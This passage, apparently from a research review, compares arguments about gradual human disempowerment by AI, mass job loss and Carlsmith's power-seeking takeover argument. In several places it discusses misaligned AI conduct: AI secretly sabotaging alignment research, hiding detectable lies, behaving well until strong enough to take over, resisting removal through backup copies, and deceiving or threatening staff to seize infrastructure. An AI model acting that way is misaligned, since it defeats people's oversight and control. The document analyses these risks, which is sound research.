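- Some might accept a century of wealth and power and not care what their AI did afterwards.
- Rivals who all want a deal may still fail to agree on how to divide the gains.
- Governments might keep the most capable AI for themselves and give the public a restricted version that would not help anyone organise against them.

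The last of these is also a form of power concentration, because the public would be worse informed but the government would remain in control. When pressed on the others, one of the authors said his main worry was that safe AI might be much less capable than unsafe AI, in which case competition could stop companies from using a known solution to alignment. This danger is plausible, but raising it concedes much of Davidson's point, because companies would then be deploying misaligned AI.

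Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the argument himself. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, selling AI that does not seek power but diverts most of what it produces to worthless ends of its own. People who use it still get ahead of those who don't, so they come to believe that AI deserves its share and choose AI systems that tell them so. Eventually more than 99 per cent of the output goes to those ends. People have less motive to stop this because nobody needs to die.

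He then considered a version in which alignment is solved but companies do not sell truthful AI, because customers prefer flattery and honest systems would make the companies look bad. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but thought culture was unlikely to change so much. He also pointed out that AI has to be accurate wherever customers can check it. Accuracy there might carry over to other subjects.

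### Is there time to respond?

Even if the danger is real, Davidson suggests leaving most of the work until later. AI systems or a small group of people could take power before anyone had time to react, so defences have to exist beforehand. A gradual loss would be visible as it happened, and by then researchers would understand it much better and have powerful AI to help them. If everybody were losing, everybody would have a strong reason to stop it. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026) takes the opposite view in its title.

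Extra time helps only if people recognise the problem while they can still act. Relative disempowerment would look like prosperity, so "Gradual Disempowerment" proposes measuring human influence directly, such as by tracking how many major company decisions AI makes. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that people now have a lot of influence but are bad at coordinating. AI could make coordination easier, perhaps by enforcing agreements between countries that distrust each other, but by then people may have too little influence to be part of the agreement. This is a good reason to improve institutions early, even if Davidson is right that the details can wait.

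Davidson also thinks the kind of AI that gradual disempowerment requires may not exist for long. Badly misaligned AI would seek power, which is the better-known danger, and well-aligned AI would help people keep their influence. Gradual disempowerment is a distinct risk only when alignment falls between the two. That period could be short because companies could assign millions of AI systems to alignment research, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. In three years, each would do over 300 years' worth of thinking.

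If those systems were broadly on people's side, they would make some progress, and better-aligned successors would make more. If they secretly sabotaged the research, the danger would again be AI that seeks power. If they did the research badly without hiding anything, Davidson thinks people would probably notice. He allows that partial alignment could still last, because it may be very hard to specify what people want, and harder as AI takes on more complex work.

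This objection works against scenarios in which AI is slightly misaligned. It is weaker against Kulveit's version, where the AI faithfully serves a company or a ministry. More alignment research would make such a system serve its institution better, but people would still have to make sure the institution served them.

### Organised resistance

Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the scenario contains only feedback that makes things worse. The critique also covers a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. People are mostly passive in both scenarios, but historically they have organised to resist such changes. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines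 in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike partly over the use of AI. Skilled professionals may be better placed to organise than earlier workers who lost their jobs to machines.

A widespread belief that AI will make people powerless could help prevent that outcome by creating opposition to it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect the development of AI.

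He also expects AI to spread unevenly. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls how companies deploy AI. A loss of influence in one place might therefore serve as a warning elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that cautious countries fall behind, but then the outcome depends on how intense international competition is and how long a country can tolerate lagging.

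The criticism that *Gradual Disempowerment* leaves out resistance is only partly fair, because the paper discusses protest and revolution and predicts that AI surveillance and policing will defeat them. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud predicts more activism, because people without jobs would have plenty of time and would depend on the government for their income. If 30 or 40 per cent of the population could spend all day blocking roads, he says, the state would collapse unless it restricted protest. Resistance would then speed up the loss of political freedom.

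Jedlička also concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that people whose livelihoods depend on AI companies may defend them. He accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out, and that some paths could still end in disempowerment. His critique gives good reason to expect more unrest than the paper describes, but much less reason to expect that people would win.

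Duvenaud doubts that elections would help. He expects every politician to promise to protect jobs from AI, but none to have an effective way to slow automation. He told 80,000 Hours that people do not get to vote on matters a government considers important enough, and that nobody held a referendum on building nuclear weapons.

Local votes on where companies may build data centres would be a weak way around this, because a town that rejected a data centre could still lose jobs to AI running elsewhere.

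Successful resistance now would also be weak evidence against the argument, because the argument predicts that people will lose political influence after they stop being needed, and most working people still live on their wages. Restrictions on automation would be stronger evidence if they survived pressure from companies and governments and slowed automation across a whole country instead of moving it elsewhere.

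### Estimates by Duvenaud and Critch

In the interview, recorded on 21 August 2025, Wiblin asked Duvenaud to divide his probability of a bad outcome between sudden and gradual disempowerment. Duvenaud gave only a total, "something like 70% to 80%". He defined doom as a world in 2100 in which "almost everything that I value has been destroyed", even if people were still alive.

The figure therefore includes sudden takeovers by AI and is not the probability of gradual disempowerment alone. Duvenaud said the most likely future was a mixture, in which gradual disempowerment progresses somewhat before alignment fails or something takes over much faster.

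Critch gave a more specific estimate in 2024, which Kulveit and colleagues quote. He saw "an additional 50% chance" that people would gradually hand over the planet to AGI and die out as a result. He placed four fifths of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. In 2021 he had put the chance of a similar outcome at 10 per cent or more this century. Neither Critch nor Duvenaud derived his estimates from a model, and Davidson's ratio is also a guess.

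Duvenaud's total also depends heavily on his values. He told Wiblin that it would be "only 5% or 10%" if he thought a future of flourishing competition was good in itself, whoever took part in it. He would then worry only about a single power permanently locking in the wrong values. But he counts a world full of fairly interesting machines as doom if his family and most other people have died to make room for it.

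## The argument about power-seeking AI, compared

Duvenaud's 70 to 80 per cent included takeovers by AI systems that seek power against the wishes of the people responsible for them. Researchers have studied that danger for longer and in more detail than the loss of paid work. The standard statement of the argument is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It divides the argument into six premises and gives each a probability. The division makes it easier to see which premises the economic argument shares.

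### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out in pursuit of objectives. They also understand the world well enough to work out what they would gain from having more computing power, or from stopping people who want to switch them off. He then argues that, by 2070:

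1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems (65 per cent).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80 per cent).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40 per cent).
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in this way and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65 per cent).
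5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity (40 per cent).
6. That will be an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

Carlsmith estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier premises were true, so he could multiply them, which gives about 5 per cent. He called the result unstable. Low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his own central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

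These views date from 2021 and 2022, when it was less clear that companies would want AI that plans and acts, which they now sell. Treating the first two premises as settled and keeping Carlsmith's other figures gives about 10 per cent. In November 2025 he gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology AI companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he added that no developer had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, at an acceptable risk. The newer figure has no end date and wasn't calculated from the six premises, so it doesn't show exactly how far his view has moved.

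Other people's estimates differ far more. In the Alignment Newsletter, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah put his own numbers into the argument and got 3 per cent, which he then corrected to about 4. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in comments on Carlsmith's report, put the probability above 77 per cent. He expected powerful AI sooner and thought that governments and companies would respond badly to warnings. *The Extinction Tournament* discusses a 2022 forecasting contest in which superforecasters, people with excellent records at prediction, put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from all causes at about 1 per cent, and subject experts put it at about 6 per cent. Extinction is a narrower outcome than disempowerment, but that alone cannot explain such a wide gap.

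Carlsmith's figures do not cover the loss of economic participation, because he left out catastrophes that do not centre on misaligned power-seeking, including those in which AI gives power to the wrong people. Such omissions can substantially lower a risk estimate. Assuming AGI arrives by 2070, *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* estimates a 6 per cent chance of existential catastrophe from losing control of it and a 12 per cent chance from all AGI-related causes. The other 6 percentage points include cases where AI makes existing dangers worse, so they are not an estimate of the risk from lost work.

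### Which premises the economic argument shares

Both arguments require very capable AI, but of different kinds. A system that excelled only at hacking and persuasion could be dangerous on Carlsmith's account without replacing most workers. Full automation requires machines that can also lay bricks, look after children and mend lifts at a competitive price. But those machines don't need plans of their own, since a large collection of specialised programs and robots could put people out of work just as thoroughly.

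Carlsmith discusses such a collection of specialised systems as a reason why his premise about incentives might be false. Translating a text or classifying proteins may not require a system that plans, and specialised workers are often the most useful kind in a factory. If all valuable work were like this, companies could automate the economy without building the systems he fears. His argument would then fail, but wages could still collapse. The economic argument also requires a stronger incentive, because it depends on companies replacing people with AI, not merely building it.

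The economic argument does not depend on the premises about alignment and power-seeking. Carlsmith gave the alignment premise a probability of only 40 per cent. He expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would not seek power under any circumstances, because machine learning selects for measurable behaviour and gives developers no direct control over a system's objectives. But a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it meets, and he thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might achieve much of this. If it does, employers will have one less reason to hesitate before giving jobs to machines, so progress on alignment could bring mass job loss closer.

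Instead of those two premises, the economic argument needs two claims about institutions. The first is that competition drives companies and governments to automate and that people cannot restrain it. The second is that people's influence depends on their work, so votes and property will not protect them once the work is gone. Computer science cannot settle either claim. The oil states offer some support for the second claim where autocrats rule, but much less in established democracies.

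Carlsmith argues that AI that does not seek power will not try to keep it when people intervene, so he finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice the harm from automation and correct it in time. The economic argument therefore depends instead on resistance to correction from owners who profit, governments afraid of falling behind and customers who like low prices.

Carlsmith's comparison with climate change suggests that such resistance can be enough. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and a consensus on the problem began to form in the 1980s, yet the problem was still getting worse when he wrote. He used this history to show that people might ignore warnings about misaligned AI, but it seems to fit the economic danger better, since neither climate change nor the economic danger involves an opponent scheming against people. Governments may still act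 sooner on jobs, because voters notice a lost job immediately, while much of the damage from a warmer climate comes later and falls on other people.

The two arguments are similar again at the premise about scale. Carlsmith points out that $1 trillion of damage equals only about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the disempowerment of everyone. A depression caused by job losses could easily exceed that sum. The economic argument would still need a reason why the loss would be permanent when no opponent is fighting to keep it that way.

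The 95 per cent for the final premise does not carry over to the economic case. Carlsmith meant disempowerment that AI systems force on people, and he allowed that sharing power with AI might be right if people chose it deliberately and with understanding. People would lose their place in the economy through millions of separate decisions to buy, hire and vote, made mostly by people who would not have chosen the final result, so the loss would probably fail his test. A country whose citizens voted to live on the proceeds of its machines, and could reverse that decision, would pass. The premise is open to dispute even for a takeover, since superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's argument gave the premise a median of 40 per cent.

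### Does AI's gain have to be people's loss?

In both arguments, machines acquire a great deal of power and people end up without it. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) shows that people do not automatically lose power when machines gain it.

Bales distinguishes "power-to", the ability to get things done, from "power-over", the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. If someone gains illegitimate power over you, you have lost power by definition. But one person can gain power-to without others losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich while patients also become able to do more. People usually expect AI to seek power because money, energy and computers are useful for almost any goal, which is a reason to expect it to seek power-to. Concluding directly from this that humans would be disempowered confuses power-to with power-over.

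Bales considers three ways in which people could lose power. AI could dominate them, controlling what they do without any right to. It could incapacitate them, so that they can no longer build a decent life. Or it could disenfranchise them by taking away their influence over the direction of civilisation.

An AI has most reason to dominate people in what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone", where it is strong enough to control them but still weak enough to want their labour or fear their interference. Force also has to work better than trade, and often it might not, because people could retaliate, perhaps with the help of other AI systems.

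Under full automation, however, AI has nothing to gain by forcing people to work and no reason to buy their labour. Bales notes that it also has one less incentive to avoid harming people who are of no value to it. The hope that AI would rather trade with people than fight them therefore depends partly on whether people have something other than labour to sell.

AI could incapacitate or disenfranchise people without controlling anyone, by taking resources they need. This does harm when supplies are limited and AI takes most of them, but not always, since a better way of mining can leave everyone with more metal. Bales expects the harm mainly from systems with vast, open-ended goals, because systems with modest goals need fewer resources. He adds in a footnote that many modest systems might together leave people without enough, as a plague of locusts strips vegetation. He does not pursue the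 idea, but it is close to the economic argument, in which thousands of companies each buy a little more land and electricity.

Large-scale incapacitation would be absolute disempowerment, but people could be disenfranchised and still live comfortably. In Bales's most extreme example, people keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. He leaves open whether this counts as disempowerment.

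A stricter form of the takeover argument avoids Bales's question by defining an AI system as capable of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed whenever it tried. If someone builds a misaligned system of this kind and it does try, the last step of the argument needs no further evidence. But someone still has to show that such a strong system is possible. Its speed and the ease of copying it would help, but whether they would be enough depends on the opposition, which could include AI systems on people's side.

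The economic argument cannot use this shortcut because it does not assume that anyone is trying to disempower humanity. It has to explain each loss of income or influence separately.

### How an automated economy would help a takeover

Carlsmith lists what a misaligned system might need to take power, including money, computers, factories and people to work for it. Companies that automate will hand over much of this anyway. He expects automated factories, vehicles, weapons and electricity grids to be much easier for AI to control than ones that depend on human labour. To misuse a staffed power station, a system would have to pay, deceive or threaten the staff, any of whom might report it. At a station without staff, it would face only security software and any other AI systems monitoring it.

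Carlsmith notes that a misaligned system's main route to power could be peaceful, such as selling valuable goods and services, and that it could behave well long after deployment because an open bid for power was not yet worth the risk. During that time, its economic effects would look like those of any other successful automation, and people could not tell from output, prices and wages whether the system was aligned.

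Reliance on AI would also make a mistake harder to correct. Carlsmith imagines a system with so many backup copies that people could remove it only by shutting down the internet or destroying every computer. They might decide to share power with it instead, though he doubts the arrangement would be stable. Removing the system would be harder still if people relied on it to survive, as in the Production Web.

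Keeping people in essential jobs would therefore offer some protection against a takeover, even if machines could do those jobs more cheaply. The amount of protection is uncertain because workers can be bribed and deceived, but a plan that relies on thousands of people following orders is harder to keep secret.

### A takeover before mass job loss

An AI takeover could also happen before mass job loss. A takeover requires AI that is better than people at a few tasks that confer power, whereas mass job loss requires employers throughout the economy to reorganise.

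*My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that AGI could speed up that reorganisation. A company that adopts computers has to find IT staff, security experts and specialist software, but AGI could do all this itself, starting the day after the company signed a contract, and could train the employees to use it. The post's strong argument for a longer delay is regulation. If superintelligence arrives quickly and regulation holds back its use, most people could still have jobs when a takeover begins. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, told Rodriguez and Cox in an 80,000 Hours interview that superintelligence appears to be only a few years away.

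Full employment would thus not be evidence that people were safe from power-seeking AI, though it might affect how the AI treated them. A system that seized control while mines and power stations still needed human crews would be in Bales's Goldilocks zone, and might force people to work. They would still take part in production, but without any of the influence that wages now bring. Bales suggests that this could be temporary, and that the system might leave people alone once it no longer needed them and they no longer threatened it. That would depend on the system having no other use for the resources people live on.

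### Speed, warnings and remedies

The table compares the two dangers as their proponents usually describe them.

| | Power-seeking AI | Loss of economic participation |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Could be sudden or gradual | Probably years or decades, depending on how fast employers and governments adopt AI |
| Warning signs | AI systems that lie, escape or take resources | Falling wages, tax revenue and labour share |
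| Main obstacle to reversal | AI systems that resist correction | People and institutions that profit from automation or depend on it |
| Who could prevent it | AI developers and their regulators | Legislatures, employers and owners of capital |
| Would solving alignment be enough? | Mostly, if every developer applied the solution | Probably not |

The difference in speed is smaller than it first appears, because Carlsmith assumes neither a sudden jump in AI's abilities nor a single system that rules the world. The path to a permanent loss differs more. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a catastrophe that spreads, overcomes attempts to stop it and then leaves people unable to recover, whereas gradual disempowerment can begin without any disaster. Emergency food stores might help survivors of a catastrophe rebuild, but they would not help restore a parliament's control over an automated economy.

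Carlsmith thinks accidents contributed to the decline of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and that a serious enough AI failure could lead to worldwide bans on certain systems. He also explains why such warnings might become rarer as AI improves: a system penalised for lying may learn to avoid only the lies its developers can detect. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which matches its own claims to Carlsmith's premises, lists as a related precondition that some systems will be aware of whether they are in training or in use.

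A power-seeking AI might learn to hide evidence of the danger, which is not a concern with wage statistics. But there may be no moment of alarm, because a labour share that falls by half a percentage point a year never causes a memorable accident. People who lose their jobs will be alarmed, but they may not be a majority until late in the process.

Slowing AI development could help against both dangers. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, counts restraint as one of three main factors in developing AI safely. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development would give people time to solve alignment, spread AI's benefits and keep power from concentrating in a few hands.

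Researchers could use the time to work on alignment, but to protect people's place in the economy, legislatures would have to use it to change taxes, ownership or employment law. Meanwhile, less capable AI could keep replacing workers. Carlsmith supports restraint but acknowledges that it could make extreme concentrations of power more likely. A government that can decide who may build advanced AI would also be well placed to decide who profits from it.

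Preventing an AI takeover may require near-perfect compliance, because a single misaligned system could take over if it were powerful and nothing else could stop it. By contrast, a single automated company hardly changes an economy in which most other companies employ people. Governments could therefore tolerate many exceptions to a rule that protected jobs, as long as competition did not make the exceptions the norm.

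Solving alignment would remove most of the danger in Carlsmith's argument, but only if developers adopted the solution even when it cost them money or made their systems less capable. Davidson thinks it would also remove most of the economic danger, apart from the risk of power concentration. One reason to doubt this is that the outcome also depends on what companies instruct AI to do. Carlsmith, who went to Anthropic to help write such instructions, has some sympathy with the view that a rule against taking over the world is easy to write and that the hard part is getting AI to obey it. An AI company has much less reason to write a rule against replacing workers, because replacing workers is part of what its customers pay for. If people wanted such a rule, they would probably need a government to impose it.

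## Mass job loss as a cause of other catastrophes

Mass job loss might make an AI takeover or a nuclear war more likely even if people eventually recover from it. People who lost their work might keep their votes and property and find another way to live within a generation, but in the meantime their governments could be too unstable to deal with other dangers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* calls this kind of harm a second-order effect and gives the example of political instability after mass unemployment. The claim that job loss could contribute to other catastrophes is easier to defend than gradual disempowerment because it does not require anyone to lose their influence permanently.

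### Risk factors

Ord calls a condition an existential risk factor if it raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, whether or not it could cause one directly. In symbols, a condition F is a risk factor for a catastrophe C if

P(C | F) > P(C | not F).

The left side is the probability of the catastrophe when F holds, and the right side is its probability when F does not. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen applied the idea to existing AI systems in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022).

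The formula can mislead when F is job loss, because rapid AI progress could cause both mass unemployment and an AI takeover. The two might often occur together even if unemployment did not contribute to the takeover. Ord's own test avoids this problem. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he asks how far the total risk would fall if someone could press a button that removed a single condition. For job loss, that means comparing a world of mass unemployment with one where AI is equally capable but most people have kept their jobs.

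Ord puts the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six. He guesses that ruling out war between great powers would remove a tenth of it, or between one and two percentage points. He gives climate change about a 1 in 1,000 chance of directly causing an existential catastrophe, but thinks it could indirectly raise the total by as much as one percentage point, ten times the direct risk, by straining international relations and using up governments' capacity to solve other problems.

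In an interview with Andy Fitch for the Los Angeles Review of Books' blog, Ord named mass unemployment from AI as another possible risk factor. He said governments might not know how to support citizens who no longer earned wages, and opportunistic politicians might demand radical policies. He recalled the twentieth century's experiments with communism and totalitarianism, and wondered what new ideologies might emerge.

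To illustrate how much a modest effect could matter, suppose, using invented numbers, that mass job loss makes each of three independent existential catastrophes a quarter more likely.

| Existential catastrophe caused by | Probability without mass job loss | Probability with mass job loss |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 8% | 10% |
| Engineered pandemic | 3% | 3.75% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 1.25% |
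| Any of the three | 11.7% | 14.5% |

Mass job loss then adds 2.8 percentage points to the total. If it has a 40 per cent chance of happening, it adds about 1.1 points to the risk that people face today. Suppose that mass job loss, if it happens, also has a 1 per cent chance of becoming a permanent catastrophe by itself. This adds only 0.4 points to today's risk, so most of the added risk comes through the other three catastrophes.

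The result depends heavily on the assumption that mass job loss makes each catastrophe 25% more likely. If the increase were only 5%, the indirect effect would be about 0.2 points, smaller than the direct effect.

A pandemic or a nuclear war would also kill the owners of the machines and people who had kept their jobs. An extinction that job losses had helped to cause would be permanent, even if a government could eventually have reversed the job losses themselves.

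Ord warns that people can misuse the concept of a risk factor by relabelling whatever they already wanted to work on, since almost anything good for society, such as better education, might lower existential risk a little. Advocates of employment policy could easily do this. Ord also points out that risk factors overlap, so removing one achieves less after another is gone. If a lasting peace between the great powers had already made nuclear war very unlikely, protecting jobs would do little more to prevent one.

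### Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm"

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024; published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025) describes how several harms from AI might combine. The paper's scenario, "the perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040 and named after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. In it, each harm makes the others harder to contain.

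| Harm | The world in 2040 | What becomes more difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Deepfakes and personalised propaganda make rational public debate nearly impossible | Agreeing on what has gone wrong |
| Insecurity | Hackers use household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to create deadlier pathogens | Keeping essential services running |
| Surveillance and loss of trust | Democracies as well as autocracies watch their citizens, who censor themselves | Criticising a government, or believing it in an emergency |
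| Economic destabilisation | Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025 | Supporting people through a crisis |
| Rights infringement | AI systems collect private data and single people out unfairly | Protesting and obtaining redress |

New jobs never appear in large numbers because AI systems do their own maintenance and even much of the creative work. Universal basic income falls short because companies resist the taxes needed to pay for it and politicians cannot overcome that resistance. The richest 0.1 per cent of people own more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-led one, with rival technologies and digital currencies, and smaller countries have to join one or risk isolation.

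The trigger is an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents. Billions of people lose electricity, financial markets crash and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people too suspicious of one another and of their governments to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail under the strain. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

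Job loss is one of several causes in this scenario, and Kasirzadeh does not try to separate its contribution. The cyberattack could happen even with full employment, but unemployment leaves people with fewer resources when the power fails and more reason to riot. The scenario requires much less automation than most arguments about lost work do, because about three fifths of the old jobs still exist when society collapses.

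Kasirzadeh uses the scenario to illustrate her accumulative hypothesis, in which many different AI systems each harm some part of society and the harms then amplify one another. These smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". She contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, in which a single misaligned superintelligence has influence over almost every part of society and does the damage abruptly. She takes Ord to represent the decisive view because he describes an existential catastrophe as "the decisive moment of human history".

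The two views overlap. In Ord's terms, the unemployment and distrust in Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario are risk factors that worsen the consequences of the cyberattack. Kasirzadeh also claims that such conditions compound. If she is right, studying each one separately would underestimate the total danger.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or failing to recover. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki insist on separating recoverable catastrophes from irreversible ones so that evidence for the first is not mistaken for evidence for the second.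 Kasirzadeh allows that her hypothesis could be read more weakly, as a claim about catastrophic rather than existential risk, and her scenario supports that reading much better. People do little in her scenario except riot, which fits Jedlička's complaint that gradual scenarios give people too small a role.

### How to find the threshold

The accumulative hypothesis relies on a critical threshold, past which a modest shock causes society to collapse. Kasirzadeh states that working out the threshold's value is beyond the scope of her paper. She suggests looking for it with risk assessments, historical precedents, expert opinion and continuous monitoring, and she wants researchers to simulate how the harms interact. The 40 per cent job loss she describes is part of a hypothetical scenario and is not an estimate of the threshold.

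Without a threshold, the hypothesis is difficult to test. A society that has absorbed ten years of job losses might be resilient, or a single blackout might be enough to make it collapse. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh of the London School of Economics uses the example of a financial crisis to explain why the two could look the same from outside. Banks spent decades reducing the cash they held in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so individual failures did little harm and did not lead to stricter rules. Borrowing stopped protecting the banks only when nearly all of them were short of cash at once.

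Unemployment could erode protection in a similar way. People who lose their jobs borrow from relatives, move in with their parents or claim benefits, which works as long as enough other people are still earning.

Vredenburgh points to stress tests as a way to observe fragility before a crisis. Central banks calculate whether a bank could meet its obligations after a sudden shock, and she says researchers still need to develop similar measures of society's vulnerability to AI. A finance ministry could, for instance, calculate how long it could pay unemployment benefits if a fifth of all wages disappeared within two years, and what would happen if a cyberattack then closed the banks for a week. Repeating this calculation each year would show whether the country was becoming more fragile, although it would not reveal Kasirzadeh's threshold.

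Even a government with good measurements might not act on them. Vredenburgh notes that each decision to build or deploy another AI system adds very little risk, so a rule of caution applied to one decision at a time would approve nearly all of them. For example, one employer's decision to replace 50 clerks will not bring down civilisation. The risk is large only when all the decisions are added together.

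### Unrest and authoritarian rule

The argument that job loss is a risk factor requires evidence that it makes politics more dangerous. Sterri and Skjelbred's *Automation and Its Discontents*, a paper from the University of Oslo, suggests several ways it might. One is that rapid unemployment, especially among educated people, could increase the number who are both able and willing to use AI to commit atrocities. The paper cites Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor's research on Palestinian suicide attackers between 2000 and 2006, which found that high unemployment allowed armed groups to recruit better educated and more experienced attackers. This is evidence that unemployment can raise the skill of recruits where armed groups are already recruiting, but it does not show that unemployment would turn many biologists or programmers elsewhere into terrorists.

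Sterri and Skjelbred also fear a fascist or authoritarian backlash. The usual example is Germany, where the Nazi party's share of the vote rose from 2.6 per cent in 1928 to 37.3 per cent in July 1932, when about six million Germans were out of work. But roughly a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933, and the United States remained a democracy and expanded its welfare programmes. Unemployed Germans were also more inclined to vote for the Communists than for the Nazis. Mass unemployment can help an authoritarian party to power, but how it does so depends on the country's institutions and on which parties offer an explanation for it.

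*Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2023 survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians. Respondents predicted how a company's use of AI would affect its profits, customers and workers, and a statistical method grouped people with similar answers. The largest group, 37.5 per cent, expected AI to replace workers' skills, lower wages and make products worse and more expensive. Another 33.5 per cent thought it would make workers better at their jobs.

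Compared with this second group, Americans who expected AI to replace workers were more likely to have voted for Donald Trump in 2020, while Canadians with the same expectation were more likely to have voted for the left-wing New Democratic Party in 2021. Fear of job loss is therefore not tied to one side of politics. The survey cannot show that this fear changed anyone's vote, because the elections took place two or three years earlier and party loyalty may have shaped what respondents thought about AI.

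Borwein and colleagues also found that people who expected AI to replace workers were more supportive of reducing immigration. In earlier waves of automation, populist parties blamed migrants and foreign trade for job losses caused by machines. A government elected on that basis could be more hostile to minorities and still do nothing about AI.

### Conflict between states

There is less evidence that job loss leads to war. Sterri and Skjelbred argue that widespread automation could raise geopolitical tension and instability within countries, making nuclear war and engineered pandemics more likely. In support, they cite Caldara and Iacoviello, who use newspaper reports to track geopolitical risk. But Caldara and Iacoviello mainly study the reverse effect, finding that higher tension tends to precede lower investment and employment.

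Unemployment could lead to conflict through trade if voters who fear for their jobs demand tariffs that provoke other countries. The survey by Borwein and colleagues offers little support for this. When people could choose up to three policies from a list, those who expected AI to help workers were more likely to choose trade restrictions than those who expected it to replace them. Tariffs might be more popular among people who have lost their jobs, but the survey did not examine that group separately.

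Competition between countries over AI, as between Kasirzadeh's rival blocs, could also worsen both unemployment and conflict. In that case, protecting jobs would not remove the main cause of the conflict. Unemployment might even make some governments less aggressive, if they needed their money and soldiers at home. Ord's suggestion that job loss could raise international tension remains reasonable, but this evidence does not justify assuming a large effect.

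### Weaker capacity to govern AI

The best evidence concerns people's willingness to take part in decisions about AI. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (2026) analysed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Most tended to think AI would eliminate more jobs than it created. Those who thought so were less satisfied with democracy and less engaged in the politics of technology, even after controlling for age, education and politics.

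An experiment with 1,202 people in the United Kingdom, repeated with 1,200 in the United States, tested whether the belief causes the disaffection. Some participants read that AI would replace more jobs than it created, and others read the reverse. The first group reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and less willingness to engage politically with future AI developments. ScienceBlog described the British effect as "very large".

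Such an experiment measures how people feel just after reading a short text, and the feeling may fade within days. It also doesn't directly measure the effects of losing a job. But LMU's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026), a press release from the Munich university where some of the researchers work, points out that the effects appear even though AI has had only a limited impact on employment so far. Fear of job loss could therefore weaken democratic control of AI years before the losses occur.

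*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that politicians tend to react late to labour market changes, especially when companies present them as successful innovation. Governments may not notice the damage until it shows up in tax receipts and demand for social services, and by then institutions may already have suffered badly. *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that current models differ widely on which occupations and industries are vulnerable, so governments that want to prepare may not know which workers to help.

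Ord's point about climate change also applies to mass job loss. A government that has to find incomes for millions of people has less time and money for inspecting AI laboratories or preparing for pandemics. It may also be reluctant to restrict AI companies if their taxes pay for the benefits.

### Could displaced workers win a ban on advanced AI?

Sterri and Skjelbred's main argument is that anger about lost jobs might instead lead to much stricter control of AI and so reduce the risk of a takeover. They want a long-lasting international ban on advanced AI research and ask what could create enough political support for one.

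The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne propose using AI accidents as warnings to build support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that this would work. Companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, a very large one might come too late, and a misaligned system might behave well until it was strong enough to take over. They argue that mass unemployment would be much harder to dismiss. It would also mobilise trade unions, and perhaps small businesses and employers' organisations, which have more members and more political campaigning experience than AI safety groups.

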